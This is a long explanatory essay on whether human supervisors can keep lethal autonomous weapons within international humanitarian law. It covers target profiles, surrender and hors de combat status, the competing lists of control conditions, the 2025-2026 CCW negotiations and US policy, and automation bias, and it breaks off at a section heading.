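# Human supervision of lethal autonomous weapons: the conditions it needs and why war rarely provides them

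## The weapon, its supervisor and the rules of war

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The simplest ones are old. A sea mine that explodes when a hull touches it fits the definition, and states agreed treaty rules for such mines in 1907. More recent examples include ship-mounted guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles, and "loitering" munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors pick up a target. Some of these weapons use artificial intelligence, but a weapon can be autonomous without it.

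Many autonomous weapons have a supervisor, a human operator who watches the active weapon and can stop it. The commander decides to activate the weapon and sets its targets, area and duration. In a small unit, one person may do both jobs. The supervisor and the commander must both obey international humanitarian law (IHL), the laws of war that protect civilians and fighters who can no longer fight. Whether a supervisor can keep the weapon's attacks within that law depends partly on what happens between activation and strike, and partly on how much the law leaves to human judgement.

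### From activation to strike

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote the laws of war, describes the mechanism of an autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). A person activates the weapon. Its sensors measure physical features of the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio emissions. Software compares the measurements with a target profile, a generalised set of sensor readings that represents a type of target. A profile might be the infrared and radar signature of a class of tank, or the speed and heading of a missile. When the measurements match, the weapon strikes.

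For example, a commander might choose an area and a time limit, then launch a munition built to destroy tanks. The munition circles the area while its sensors take readings from the vehicles below. If one vehicle's readings fall within the target profile, the munition dives on it without anyone having selected that vehicle.

Profiles for people are possible too. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow suggested one that would count any human-sized heat signature as an enemy soldier if it lay within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm.

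Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explain that this design keeps the user from knowing in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, when or where. The profile describes a class of things, any of which might turn up. A sensor reading sets off the strike, so its time and place depend on what the sensors detect. People also make their choices earlier than they would with a rifle, and by the time of the strike the tanks may have left and a farmer may have driven in. Wood (2025) defends autonomous weapons in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* but accepts that farm or construction machinery can set off anti-tank weapons that search for engine noise or ground vibration.

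Diplomats discuss rules for "lethal autonomous weapon systems" in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty framework. According to a United Nations transcript, the CCW's expert group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. The group's draft of December 2025, the *Rolling Text* (2025), treats a weapon as autonomous even if a human operator has set the parameters of the target. For example, an operator may instruct a weapon to attack tanks within an area, but the weapon still selects which tank to attack.

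### Three places for a human

Armed forces can place a person at different points in this sequence, and the arrangements differ most in what happens when that person does nothing.

Some weapons require a human to approve each attack. A familiar example is the remotely controlled drone, whose pilot studies the video, chooses a vehicle and fires. If the pilot hesitates or looks away, the drone does not attack. Sparrow points out that a weapon that needs this approval no longer counts as autonomous, because it cannot attack without a human.

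Under supervised autonomy, also called "human on the loop", the weapon attacks unless a human stops it. The close-in guns that defend warships against missiles commonly work this way. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use have this kind of real-time supervision, with mines as the main exception.

Mines are a familiar example of a weapon with no human able to intervene. An anti-vehicle mine may lie under a road long after the soldiers who buried it have left, and nobody can stop it from exploding when a bus drives over it.

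These labels describe how people use a weapon at a given moment more than the hardware itself. Some weapons have several modes, and a supervised weapon whose radio link has failed has no supervisor until the link returns. Sparrow notes that requiring approval for every attack, which looks like the safest choice, would stop the weapon from operating where communications are down or where the fighting moves too fast for people to decide well. Those conditions are two of the main reasons to build it. Supervised autonomy is attractive because it seems to keep both the speed and a human supervisor.

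### What people have to judge

The rules that matter most stand in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and in customary law.

Distinction means that an attacker may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Before an attack on an object, someone has to judge whether it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action, through its nature, location, purpose or use, and whether destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. Before an attack on a person, someone has to judge status and conduct, because civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Motive can decide whether they are doing so, as in the ICRC's example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The law forbids attacking the thief if the theft is for personal gain, but permits it if the theft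 is meant to help the enemy, for as long as that participation lasts. The two thefts look identical from above. Where doubt remains, the Protocol presumes that the person is a civilian.

Distinction also protects enemy fighters who are hors de combat, or out of the fight. Article 41 of the Protocol covers fighters who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. They keep this protection as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. Someone therefore has to judge whether a particular fighter is still able to fight and intends to. The article also protects anyone whom the attacker *should* have recognised as out of the fight, so failure to notice is not always an excuse. DCAF, a Geneva-based centre for security governance, explains in its guidance on surrender that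 killing a fighter who has surrendered is a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court.

Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage. Before the attack, a person has to estimate both the harm and the advantage, which share no unit of measurement. The harm includes foreseeable indirect effects, such as a hospital losing power after a strike on the grid. The advantage also changes over time. Destroying a radar station may matter a great deal an hour before an air raid and very little the day after.

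The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets, reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. Applying the rule requires a judgement about alternatives, such as whether there was time to check the target again or whether a different weapon would have achieved the same result with less danger to people nearby.

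These rules do not bar machines from helping. Bruun and colleagues found that states seem to agree that people may use autonomous functions to inform and carry out parts of these judgements. States also widely accept that there is a limit but disagree about where it lies. The ICRC leaves technical tasks to machines but holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful, because the answer depends on context that no one can express as numbers in a target profile.

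### The commander's forecast and the supervisor's duty

The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, so the ICRC reasons that each strike by an autonomous weapon must satisfy every rule on attacks. The rules bind people, and no person selects the target after activation, so activation is the last point at which a person is certain to be able to apply them. The ICRC concludes that the commander must assess, at that point, every strike the weapon might carry out, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

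How hard it is to assess a weapon's possible strikes depends on the limits the commander sets. A commander can think through the few strikes possible when a munition searches empty desert for ten minutes, but no one could list all those possible when it searches a town for six hours. The ICRC concludes that the assessment is possible only under strict limits on the type of target, the area, the duration, the number of strikes and the presence of civilians. It wants states to write such limits into a treaty, and again warned them to act now in its November 2026 statement, *Autonomous weapons*.

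Not everyone accepts the argument. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an "attack" with such a weapon begins. It chose activation as the starting point partly because a treaty on mines applies several of its rules from the moment soldiers lay the mine. Bruun and colleagues also record a dispute over whether the "specific military objective" that the law requires can be a class of targets or must be one particular target.

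Wood and the ICRC disagree about mistakes that the commander expects. Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians among the staff. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would recognise uniforms well and weapons less well. It would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because its software mistakes some mops for rifles and some telephone receivers for pistols. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, so is the drone, and the duty to minimise harm obliges the commander to choose it. The ICRC treats foreseeable errors more strictly. In its view, a commander launches an indiscriminate attack by activating a weapon against enemy vehicles where civilian vehicles can reasonably be expected to trigger strikes, and the law forbids such an attack regardless of the balance of harm.

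Wood's comparison is hard to reject if the commander knows how often the drone will err inside that building. Without that error rate, nobody can make the comparison, and the stricter test seems the safer reading. A supervisor would be useful on either view, because someone who sees the mop in time can stop the shot. If such supervision is feasible, the duty to minimise harm is a reason to provide it.

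The supervisor's legal role comes from the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. The commander's assessment is a forecast and can be wrong. Article 57 of the Protocol requires people to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The ICRC infers that instructions issued beforehand can never be sufficient precautions on their own, and that designers must either enable a person to monitor the situation and deactivate the weapon in time or give the weapon a reliable way to destroy or neutralise itself.

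Besides having access to a stop button, the supervisor therefore has to notice the change, understand its legal significance and act before the strike. The words "becomes apparent" also contain a possible loophole. A commander might seem to escape the duty by choosing a weapon too fast for anyone to follow, because the change would not become apparent to anyone in time. The ICRC answers that the choice of weapon is itself subject to precautions. If another weapon would have allowed a human to intervene and spare civilians, and using it was feasible, the law may require it.

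### A soldier lays down a rifle

Suppose a commander has activated a weapon against enemy infantry in a strip of woodland. The weapon uses Sparrow's target profile, a warm body within half a metre of a gun, and a supervisor is watching the video. One of the soldiers decides to surrender, bends down and lays a rifle on the ground.

Until they surrender, the soldier is a combatant and a lawful target. Once the rifle is down and both hands are in the air, the soldier is hors de combat and Article 41 forbids the attack. The sensors still detect a warm body beside a gun, so the profile continues to match until the soldier steps away. It also matches a wounded soldier who has collapsed on top of the rifle. Designers could add posture to the profile, but the ICRC warns that a soldier laying down a weapon and one preparing to shoulder it may look similar to the sensors. Wounds are even harder to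 recognise, because an injured person may lie motionless, gesture incoherently in pain or move towards the enemy line in search of help.

Sparrow argues that recognising surrender takes more than eyesight because it means recognising an intention. Soldiers who surrender intend to stop fighting and to make this so plain to the enemy that missing it would be negligent. The signals vary with the setting and the type of unit, and even the white flag is ambiguous. The ICRC lists Belgium and France among the states that read it as surrender, and Canada and the United States among those that read it as a wish to negotiate. Sparrow also raises the problem of perfidy, the abuse of the law's protection for military gain. Feigned surrender is the standard example. If a weapon spares everyone with raised hands, soldiers can raise their hands until it has flown past and then pick up their rifles, but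 a weapon designed to treat raised hands with suspicion will kill some people who are sincerely surrendering.

Wood replies that critics such as Sparrow demand more than the law requires. Article 41 protects people who clearly express surrender, so the burden is on them to show their intention, and attackers don't have to guess it. The accepted gestures are visible acts that also make the person less dangerous, and software can recognise them. Wood cites reports that South Korean sentry guns can demand surrender aloud and identify several signs of it. The law also judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time, a principle from the Hostages Case, a war crimes trial after the Second World War. A pilot strafing a trench can hardly tell who is wounded, so the law does not require it, but it does require infantry clearing the same trench to identify the wounded because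 they are able to.

Wood now has the stronger argument about gestures of surrender, because Sparrow was writing in 2015, when machines could not yet reliably recognize objects from a moving platform. But a sentry gun that calls out a demand to surrender tells people what to do and gives them a chance to do it, while the soldier in the woods may have two seconds and no idea that the weapon is overhead.

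The principle about available information is also a weaker defence for supervised weapons than for pilots, because a live video feed puts the supervisor in a position closer to that of the infantry. If the feed plainly shows someone with their rifle on the ground and their hands in the air, the information was available, and letting the strike go ahead is hard to justify.

The two sides nearly agree on a minimum requirement. The law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Wood accepts, in a note, that an autonomous weapon therefore arguably needs at least some means of recognising people hors de combat, unless the commander uses it in a way that avoids the problem, such as for a single strike after which it cannot go on to kill the wounded. The ICRC raises the same concern about swarms, which could hit people again after a first strike had disabled them.

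Whether a soldier counts as out of the fight, or hors de combat, may depend on the weapon the soldier faces. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, Umbrello and Wood (2021) imagined a tank column that meets a platoon armed only with rifles, far from any other troops. They argued that the platoon is already hors de combat, although it is armed and has not surrendered, because its rifles cannot harm the tanks or affect their mission. If the tanks had friendly foot soldiers beside them, the platoon would not be hors de combat, because it could shoot those soldiers. By this reasoning, the soldier in the wood might deserve protection before the rifle touches the ground, if the only thing in range is a machine that bullets cannot damage. Wood has since taken a narrower view, holding in the 2025 article that an enemy who is neither detained nor incapacitated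 can still act lethally. If the earlier argument is right, a supervisor also needs to know where friendly troops are, which the weapon's camera may not show.

The war in Ukraine shows that soldiers can surrender to a machine when a person is watching through it. Under a Ukrainian programme called "I Want to Live", Russian soldiers arrange a meeting point, raise their hands in front of a drone and follow it to Ukrainian troops. The military lawyers William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte argue in *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023) that such a surrender is legally effective because the operator sees the gesture, acknowledges it by moving the drone up and down, and leads the prisoner away. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade announced that its drone and ground-robot operators had forced Russian troops in a fortified position to surrender before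 any infantry went in, according to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*.

Human operators ran the machines in these cases, so the cases are evidence that a camera and a radio link can convey a surrender to a person, but little evidence of whether software alone would have recognised it. Human control doesn't guarantee that a surrender will be accepted, either. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte describe an Apache helicopter crew in Iraq who killed two insurgents trying to surrender, after receiving legal advice that nobody can surrender to an aircraft.

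Sparrow describes several possible standards for how reliably a weapon must recognise surrender, without settling on one. The weapon might have to do as well as real soldiers, who are sometimes careless, or as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check. The most demanding standard is near perfection, on the ground that people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked. In an earlier article, *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, Wood argues that reliability is not a simple measure, because it varies with the context and the user. If so, tests of supervised autonomy should assess the weapon and the supervisor together, in the setting where they will work.

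Sparrow's distinction between a "tight leash" and a "long leash" shows what supervision could contribute. A heavyweight torpedo, which may run for thirty or forty minutes before it hits, is on a tight leash. If the target ship surrenders during the run, Sparrow calls the result a tragedy and not a war crime, because a person checked the target at launch. A weapon that hunts over a wide area for weeks is on a long leash, because no human has assessed whether the particular target it strikes has surrendered. Sparrow remained undecided about whether such use could be ethical.

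A supervisor can in principle restore closer control over the weapon by checking each target just before the strike. But if the weapon has misclassified the soldier in the wood, the screen will show an ordinary valid target, and the supervisor will have to spot the surrender unaided.

### A warship instead of a soldier

Most of these difficulties shrink when the target is an enemy destroyer rather than a soldier. Warships, tanks, fighter jets and military radars are military objectives by nature, meaning that their military character makes them objectives whatever they are doing. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, location or purpose, such as a hotel while troops sleep in it or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. According to the ICRC, a merchant ship is unlikely to set off a weapon triggered by the signature of a military submarine, but utility trucks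 full of fleeing civilians could easily set off a weapon aimed at similar trucks that soldiers have taken over. It concludes that states should allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature.

The commander's forecast is much more dependable at sea. A destroyer that is a lawful target at activation will almost certainly still be one an hour later, whereas the soldier's status changed in the time it takes to bend down. Wood adds that no one could reasonably mistake a combat ship for a civilian one, and Sparrow notes that every ship has its own acoustic profile.

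A ship's status can still change. Ships can surrender, and they signal this with flags and lights that machines read fairly well. Sparrow also mentions warships that take on the role of hospital ships. Once a ship has sunk, the law protects the survivors in the water, since shipwreck is one of the conditions that put a person out of the fight, as Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) notes. A supervisor at sea therefore has a few large, slow signs to watch for. The supervisor above the woodland has to catch a brief gesture, made by one person among many, that the target profile does not register. A supervisor can do that harder job only under six conditions: training, time to examine the scene, calm, a working means to stop the weapon, sound components, and target recognition that stays reliable in unfamiliar surroundings.

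## The conditions that have been proposed

None of the main published lists of conditions for human control contains all six. Some come from researchers who asked what a person needs to think clearly about a target, and others from diplomats in Geneva who needed wording that governments would accept.

Many of the lists are attempts to define "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, credit the British campaign group Article 36 with making the phrase central to the debate. From 2013 the group argued that international law should require such control over individual attacks. Many governments quickly took an interest, because anyone could understand the phrase and it let delegates stop arguing about where automation ends and autonomy begins. It was also vague enough that states could all endorse it while meaning different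 things.

Amoroso and Tamburrini try to define the phrase by asking what the control is for. In their view, it should prevent violations of the law, keep someone answerable for each attack, and ensure that a person decides about people's lives and property. An arrangement can serve one of these purposes and fail another. For example, an operator who approves every target without looking at the screen may be easy to blame afterwards but does not prevent violations.

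### Sharkey's five conditions

The roboticist Noel Sharkey drew up a demanding list as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of academics and other experts. According to Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, a commander or operator should:

- have full awareness of the target area and its context when starting a specific attack;
- be able to notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning, such as a target that is no longer legitimate;
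- take an active mental part in the attack;
- have enough time to think about what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what harm might follow;
- have a means of suspending or aborting the attack quickly.

The list rests on a distinction in psychology between automatic and deliberate reasoning. Deliberate reasoning is slow and uses attention and memory, so stress or a demand for a quick answer easily disrupts it. In automatic reasoning, people quickly settle on one interpretation without looking for others. Sharkey gives the example of an observer who sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck and takes the rakes for rifles. People reasoning automatically also ignore what is out of view. A man firing a rifle looks like a fighter to an observer who hasn't seen the wolf hunting his goats.

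The least familiar of the five conditions is that the supervisor must think actively about the attack. A supervisor could understand the situation, have thirty seconds to act and a working stop button, and still just wait for the machine to finish.

Sharkey also ranks five levels of control, from a human who finds and attacks the target to a weapon that works alone. Sharkey rejects level 3, at which a program picks the target and a human approves it, because people come to trust the computer's choice and stop looking for evidence against it. The guidelines cite an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings with an interface for managing Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators working at this level were significantly less accurate.

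Supervised autonomy corresponds to level 4, which Sharkey also rejects. Nobody has to confirm the target, and the time to veto is too short for the human to consider doubts about it. The attack also goes ahead unless the human intervenes, which in Sharkey's view undermines legal presumptions that protect civilians.

The objection about time weakens as the supervisor has longer to decide. A supervisor with ten minutes to study a stationary radar would not be under time pressure. The objection about inaction applies however long the supervisor has, because the weapon would still destroy the radar if the supervisor fell asleep.

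### Awareness, time and a way to intervene

The ICRC gave a shorter list in its 2019 report *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*. To supervise a weapon effectively, an operator needs situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a way to do so, such as a communication link or physical controls. Situational awareness means knowing what is in the scene, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

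An operator needs all three conditions to intervene: awareness of the situation, enough time and a working means of control. Someone who recognises a surrender a second too late can't stop the attack, and someone whose radio link has failed can only watch. The ICRC warned that supervision is not a complete remedy even when all three conditions are met, because operators trust machines too much, lose track of what the machines are doing and feel less responsible for the result.

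*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report by Boulanin, Davison and colleagues for the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, covers more than the operator. It describes controls on the weapon, on its environment and on the interaction between human and machine. Controls on the weapon limit its targets and where and for how long it operates, and include ways to deactivate it. To control the environment, a force can use the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keep civilians out with barriers, warnings and exclusion zones. Controls on the interaction let a user supervise the weapon and intervene.

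These controls can partly substitute for one another. The munition that searches empty desert for ten minutes, for example, leaves its supervisor little to do. In a town, the supervisor would have to catch errors that empty surroundings would have prevented. But an exclusion zone doesn't always remove the need for a supervisor, because it depends on accurate information about who is inside. If refugees walk in, somebody has to notice and stop the weapon.

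### Different control for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that no single formula can suit every weapon. They consider a Dutch proposal, the "wider loop", too permissive because it would place human control at the planning stage, which does not help much when a weapon later pursues targets that nobody knew about during planning. A uniform strict rule would be too restrictive, because it would apply the same procedure to a gun that shoots down incoming rockets as to a weapon searching a city for targets.

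They propose a strict default with exceptions that states would agree internationally. Each exception would be an "if–then" rule. The "if" part would describe the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part would set the level of control. They borrow Sharkey's five levels with slight changes but judge two of them differently.

| Level of control | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
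|---|---|---|
| 1. A human selects the target and starts the attack | Ideal | Default |
| 2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses | Acceptable if the human has time and attention to deliberate | Default |
| 3. A program selects and a human must approve | Unacceptable | Possible exception for targets identified in advance, or where a human confirms that no civilians are present |
| 4. A program selects and attacks unless a human stops it | Unacceptable | Possible exception for defending occupied sites and vehicles |
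| 5. A program selects and attacks with no human involved after activation | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

The examples given for level 4 are the American Phalanx gun, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, all of which shoot down incoming projectiles. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making make a weapon less predictable, so they are reasons for stricter control. A loitering munition that searches a wood for infantry would fall under the default, and supervised autonomy would not be enough.

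The exception for defensive weapons is open to challenge. Sharkey's own example of the harm from hurried vetoes is a defensive weapon, the Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three people. There are usually few civilians among incoming missiles, but there may be friendly aircraft. An "if" part that required only that the weapon be defending an occupied site would miss that danger, so a sound rule would also have to take account of what else might be in the sky.

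Amoroso and Tamburrini add requirements that Sharkey and the ICRC's 2019 list leave out. States would have to teach users about the limits of autonomous targeting. Designers would have to give operators understandable information about how the machine processes its data, and an explanation of why it is about to act.

All these authors want a means of stopping the weapon, at least where it can attack without approval. Most also want a person who understands the scene. None lists calm as a separate condition, although the psychology Sharkey draws on depends on it. They disagree most over whether a person must think about each attack, as Sharkey holds, or whether limits set in advance can partly replace that thinking. The same disagreement recurred throughout the negotiations in Geneva.

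### The draft of December 2025

In 2023 the parties to the CCW asked their expert group to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the work and produced a series of drafts. The *Rolling Text* of 18 December 2025 was provisional, and no part of it would be treated as having consensus until the whole text did. Its central provision was that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law.

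The draft listed measures by which states should ensure this:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements;
- no significant change to the mission parameters by the weapon itself without human intervention, including through machine learning during use;
- timely deactivation, "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself;
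- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

The draft also covered training for commanders and operators, understandable interfaces, testing that includes realistic simulations, and measures against automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should cast doubt on it.

This list draws much more on the idea of limiting the weapon than on Sharkey's idea of an operator who deliberates. It does not require that anyone have a view of the scene or time to think about a target. The word "timely" applies to switching the weapon off. Because of the "and/or", a munition with a self-destruct timer and no supervisor could satisfy the measure on deactivation, so supervision is only one way of complying with the draft.

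### The order of three words

Most of the December measures were still in the draft when the group held its last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, says the draft included the chain of command, the operational limits, human authority over changes to the mission and the ability to deactivate the weapon. The organisation asked states to keep these measures, and to keep the word "human" attached to both "judgement" and "control".

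The Chair then suggested replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". In the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel supported the change because the older phrase could imply that people keep controlling the weapon while it operates. The United Kingdom argued that controls that people exercise are only part of what keeps a weapon lawful, since armed forces also build controls into equipment and procedures. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" might let a machine count as controlling itself. It also wanted judgement to come first, because people decide what the law requires and then use control to carry out that decision.

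A second sentence in the Chair's proposal drew more objections. It allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the use would comply with the law. Norway worried that a decision before activation would then always be enough, although the duty of constant care requires a new assessment when circumstances change. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act, and thought a commander might satisfy the sentence by forecasting carefully, regardless of how far the weapon could still be restrained afterwards.

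Ireland proposed that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to demand constant control and could not work in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a human is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. Norway did not read the proposal as demanding constant control. It answered that if the law requires a judgement at a certain moment, someone must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment.

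Singapore's example raises problems for both sides. If no one can intervene meaningfully in air defence, a rule requiring intervention would exclude weapons that many navies already use. But in that case, the supervisors of those weapons also offer much less protection than their presence suggests, so safety has to come from limits on where and when the weapons fire.

### The text that states adopted

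The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries backed it. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the report's definition in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The definition covers weapons and linked components that, working together, are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results without a human operator intervening.

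Sari points out that a definition based on capability is broad and might include parts of a sensor network that could contribute to an attack. It also seems to cover supervised weapons, because a ship's gun that can fire without its operator has that capability even when the operator is watching closely.

The new word order prevailed, and when the Chair presented the report a week later, he or she described a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, a specification of how people exercise them, and measures to support them. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records that the Chair also mentioned measures to reduce risk throughout the weapon's life and a requirement that people can understand its use and anticipated effects. The measure on changes to the mission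 parameters remained at least until the final hours, when Turkey put its interpretation of the measure on record.

Under the December text, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with IHL, with narrow exceptions for training and countermeasures. The last revised draft, which delegates discussed the day before adoption, omitted this provision. Cuba, New Zealand and Chile objected, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting. Chile also regretted that the text no longer gave explainability the same weight as predictability, reliability and traceability. This is a loss for supervisors, because an operator who can't find out why the weapon has chosen a target is less likely to spot a mistake before it fires.

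Two smaller cuts made during the negotiations are also relevant to supervision. A version discussed that week had dropped the explicit limit on the number of engagements, and Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for it back. Norway said that a weapon that needs new authorisation after a set number of attacks stays closer to what its commander intended. Another version still called for simulations but no longer for "realistic" ones, and United Nations records show that a delegation wanted the word restored.

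Austria told the later meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and that the outcome was well below Austria's expectations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) makes a similar complaint but calls the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

### Where governments part

The ICRC still uses the older language. Its statement of 18 November 2026 calls on states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". However, it conceded something to its opponents when it told the group in Geneva that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. It said that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, because existing rules require users to anticipate, direct and limit those effects.

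The ICRC considers the measures in the text a minimum for every autonomous weapon, although the details will vary. It would add more in a treaty. In its August 2026 working paper, it recommends a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and again asks for targets to be limited to objects that are military by nature.

Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. According to the United Nations record of its statement, it also opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Turkey and the ICRC differ less on constant control than their statements suggest. They disagree about whether the text should lead to new law, and therefore about whether anyone could hold a state to it.

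Israel and Canada did not think that states must always apply the measures. Israel called them practical tools for particular circumstances and wanted the words "where appropriate" added. Bangladesh feared that permissive wording would make essential safeguards optional. A limit on duration that a commander may apply is much weaker protection than one that the commander must apply.

Russia would leave states the most freedom. It told the later meeting that human control is an important means of ensuring compliance with the law, but that each state should choose its own forms and methods. It saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons have large advantages under IHL. Under this approach, one government could require a supervisor with a stop button while another treated the decision to launch as sufficient control, and there would be no common standard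 for judging whether either had done enough.

### Human judgement in American policy

The United States prefers the term "human judgement". In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it argued that the draft's phrase was new, that IHL did not require it, and that states interpreted "human control" differently. It opposed combining judgement and control in one standard and wanted the group to spell out existing rules and the practical measures that help implement them.

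American policy rests on Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon rule first issued in 2012. Its main requirement, which Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, is that a weapon's design must give commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" allows very different arrangements. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains in its primer on the policy that the directive does not require manual control of the weapon, and that people can exercise judgement through wider decisions about how, when, where and why to use it.

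The Pentagon revised the directive on 25 January 2023 and kept this requirement. The 2023 version, which Sari (2026) still cites in a working paper on target selection, requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden attack. This exemption resembles the exception that Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow.

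In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, issued a memo on AI strategy that put speed first. The memo did not rewrite the directive, but it ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts and set up a way to waive internal requirements that no statute imposes. The directive is itself an internal requirement, so its safeguards depend on the department's leaders being willing to keep applying them.

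### The November decision

The expert group had recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work. Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 states that already supported the elements as a basis for negotiations (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Austria warned that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not settle the open questions.

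On 21 November 2026 the conference agreed to start developing international rules (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have until late 2028 to draw up a text, and states left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended that states conclude a binding treaty by 2026 (UNODA, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

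## Training and knowledge of the system

A supervisor's screen may show how a weapon has classified a target without showing why. When a Patriot air defence battery marks a radar track as an incoming missile, its operator sees a symbol. To judge how much to trust the symbol, the operator has to know what the radar measured, which flight paths fit the target profile for that kind of missile, and which friendly aircraft sometimes fly those paths.

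The operator has to know which conditions cause the system to make errors, and whether and how the display marks doubtful classifications, because the same symbol may stand for both a near-perfect match and a marginal one. The operator must also know the law. A weapon that is working correctly can still be about to strike a soldier who has just surrendered, and a supervisor who has learned to watch only for malfunctions would see no reason to stop it.

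### Trust that fits the case

This knowledge is meant to produce calibrated trust, or relying on a system only as far as it is reliable in the case at hand. A weapon's average record can be a poor guide to how reliable it is in a particular case. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Over thirty days, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

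If the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in every 4,500 for a missile, it would have classified friendly aircraft correctly 99.98 per cent of the time. It would still have raised about nine false alarms, as many as there were real missiles, so each alarm would have had only an even chance of being genuine. In a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft about, an operator could trust the same software nearly completely.

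People with automation bias rely too much on a system, so they may act on a wrong output or fail to act because the system raised no alarm. A reliable system can make this bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

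The opposite mistake is disuse, or rejecting a system that is right, which psychologists also call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, puts more blame on how the Navy and its contractors developed the software. Both explanations may be right, since people easily discount information that a display presents badly.

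### Experiments with friendly and enemy aircraft

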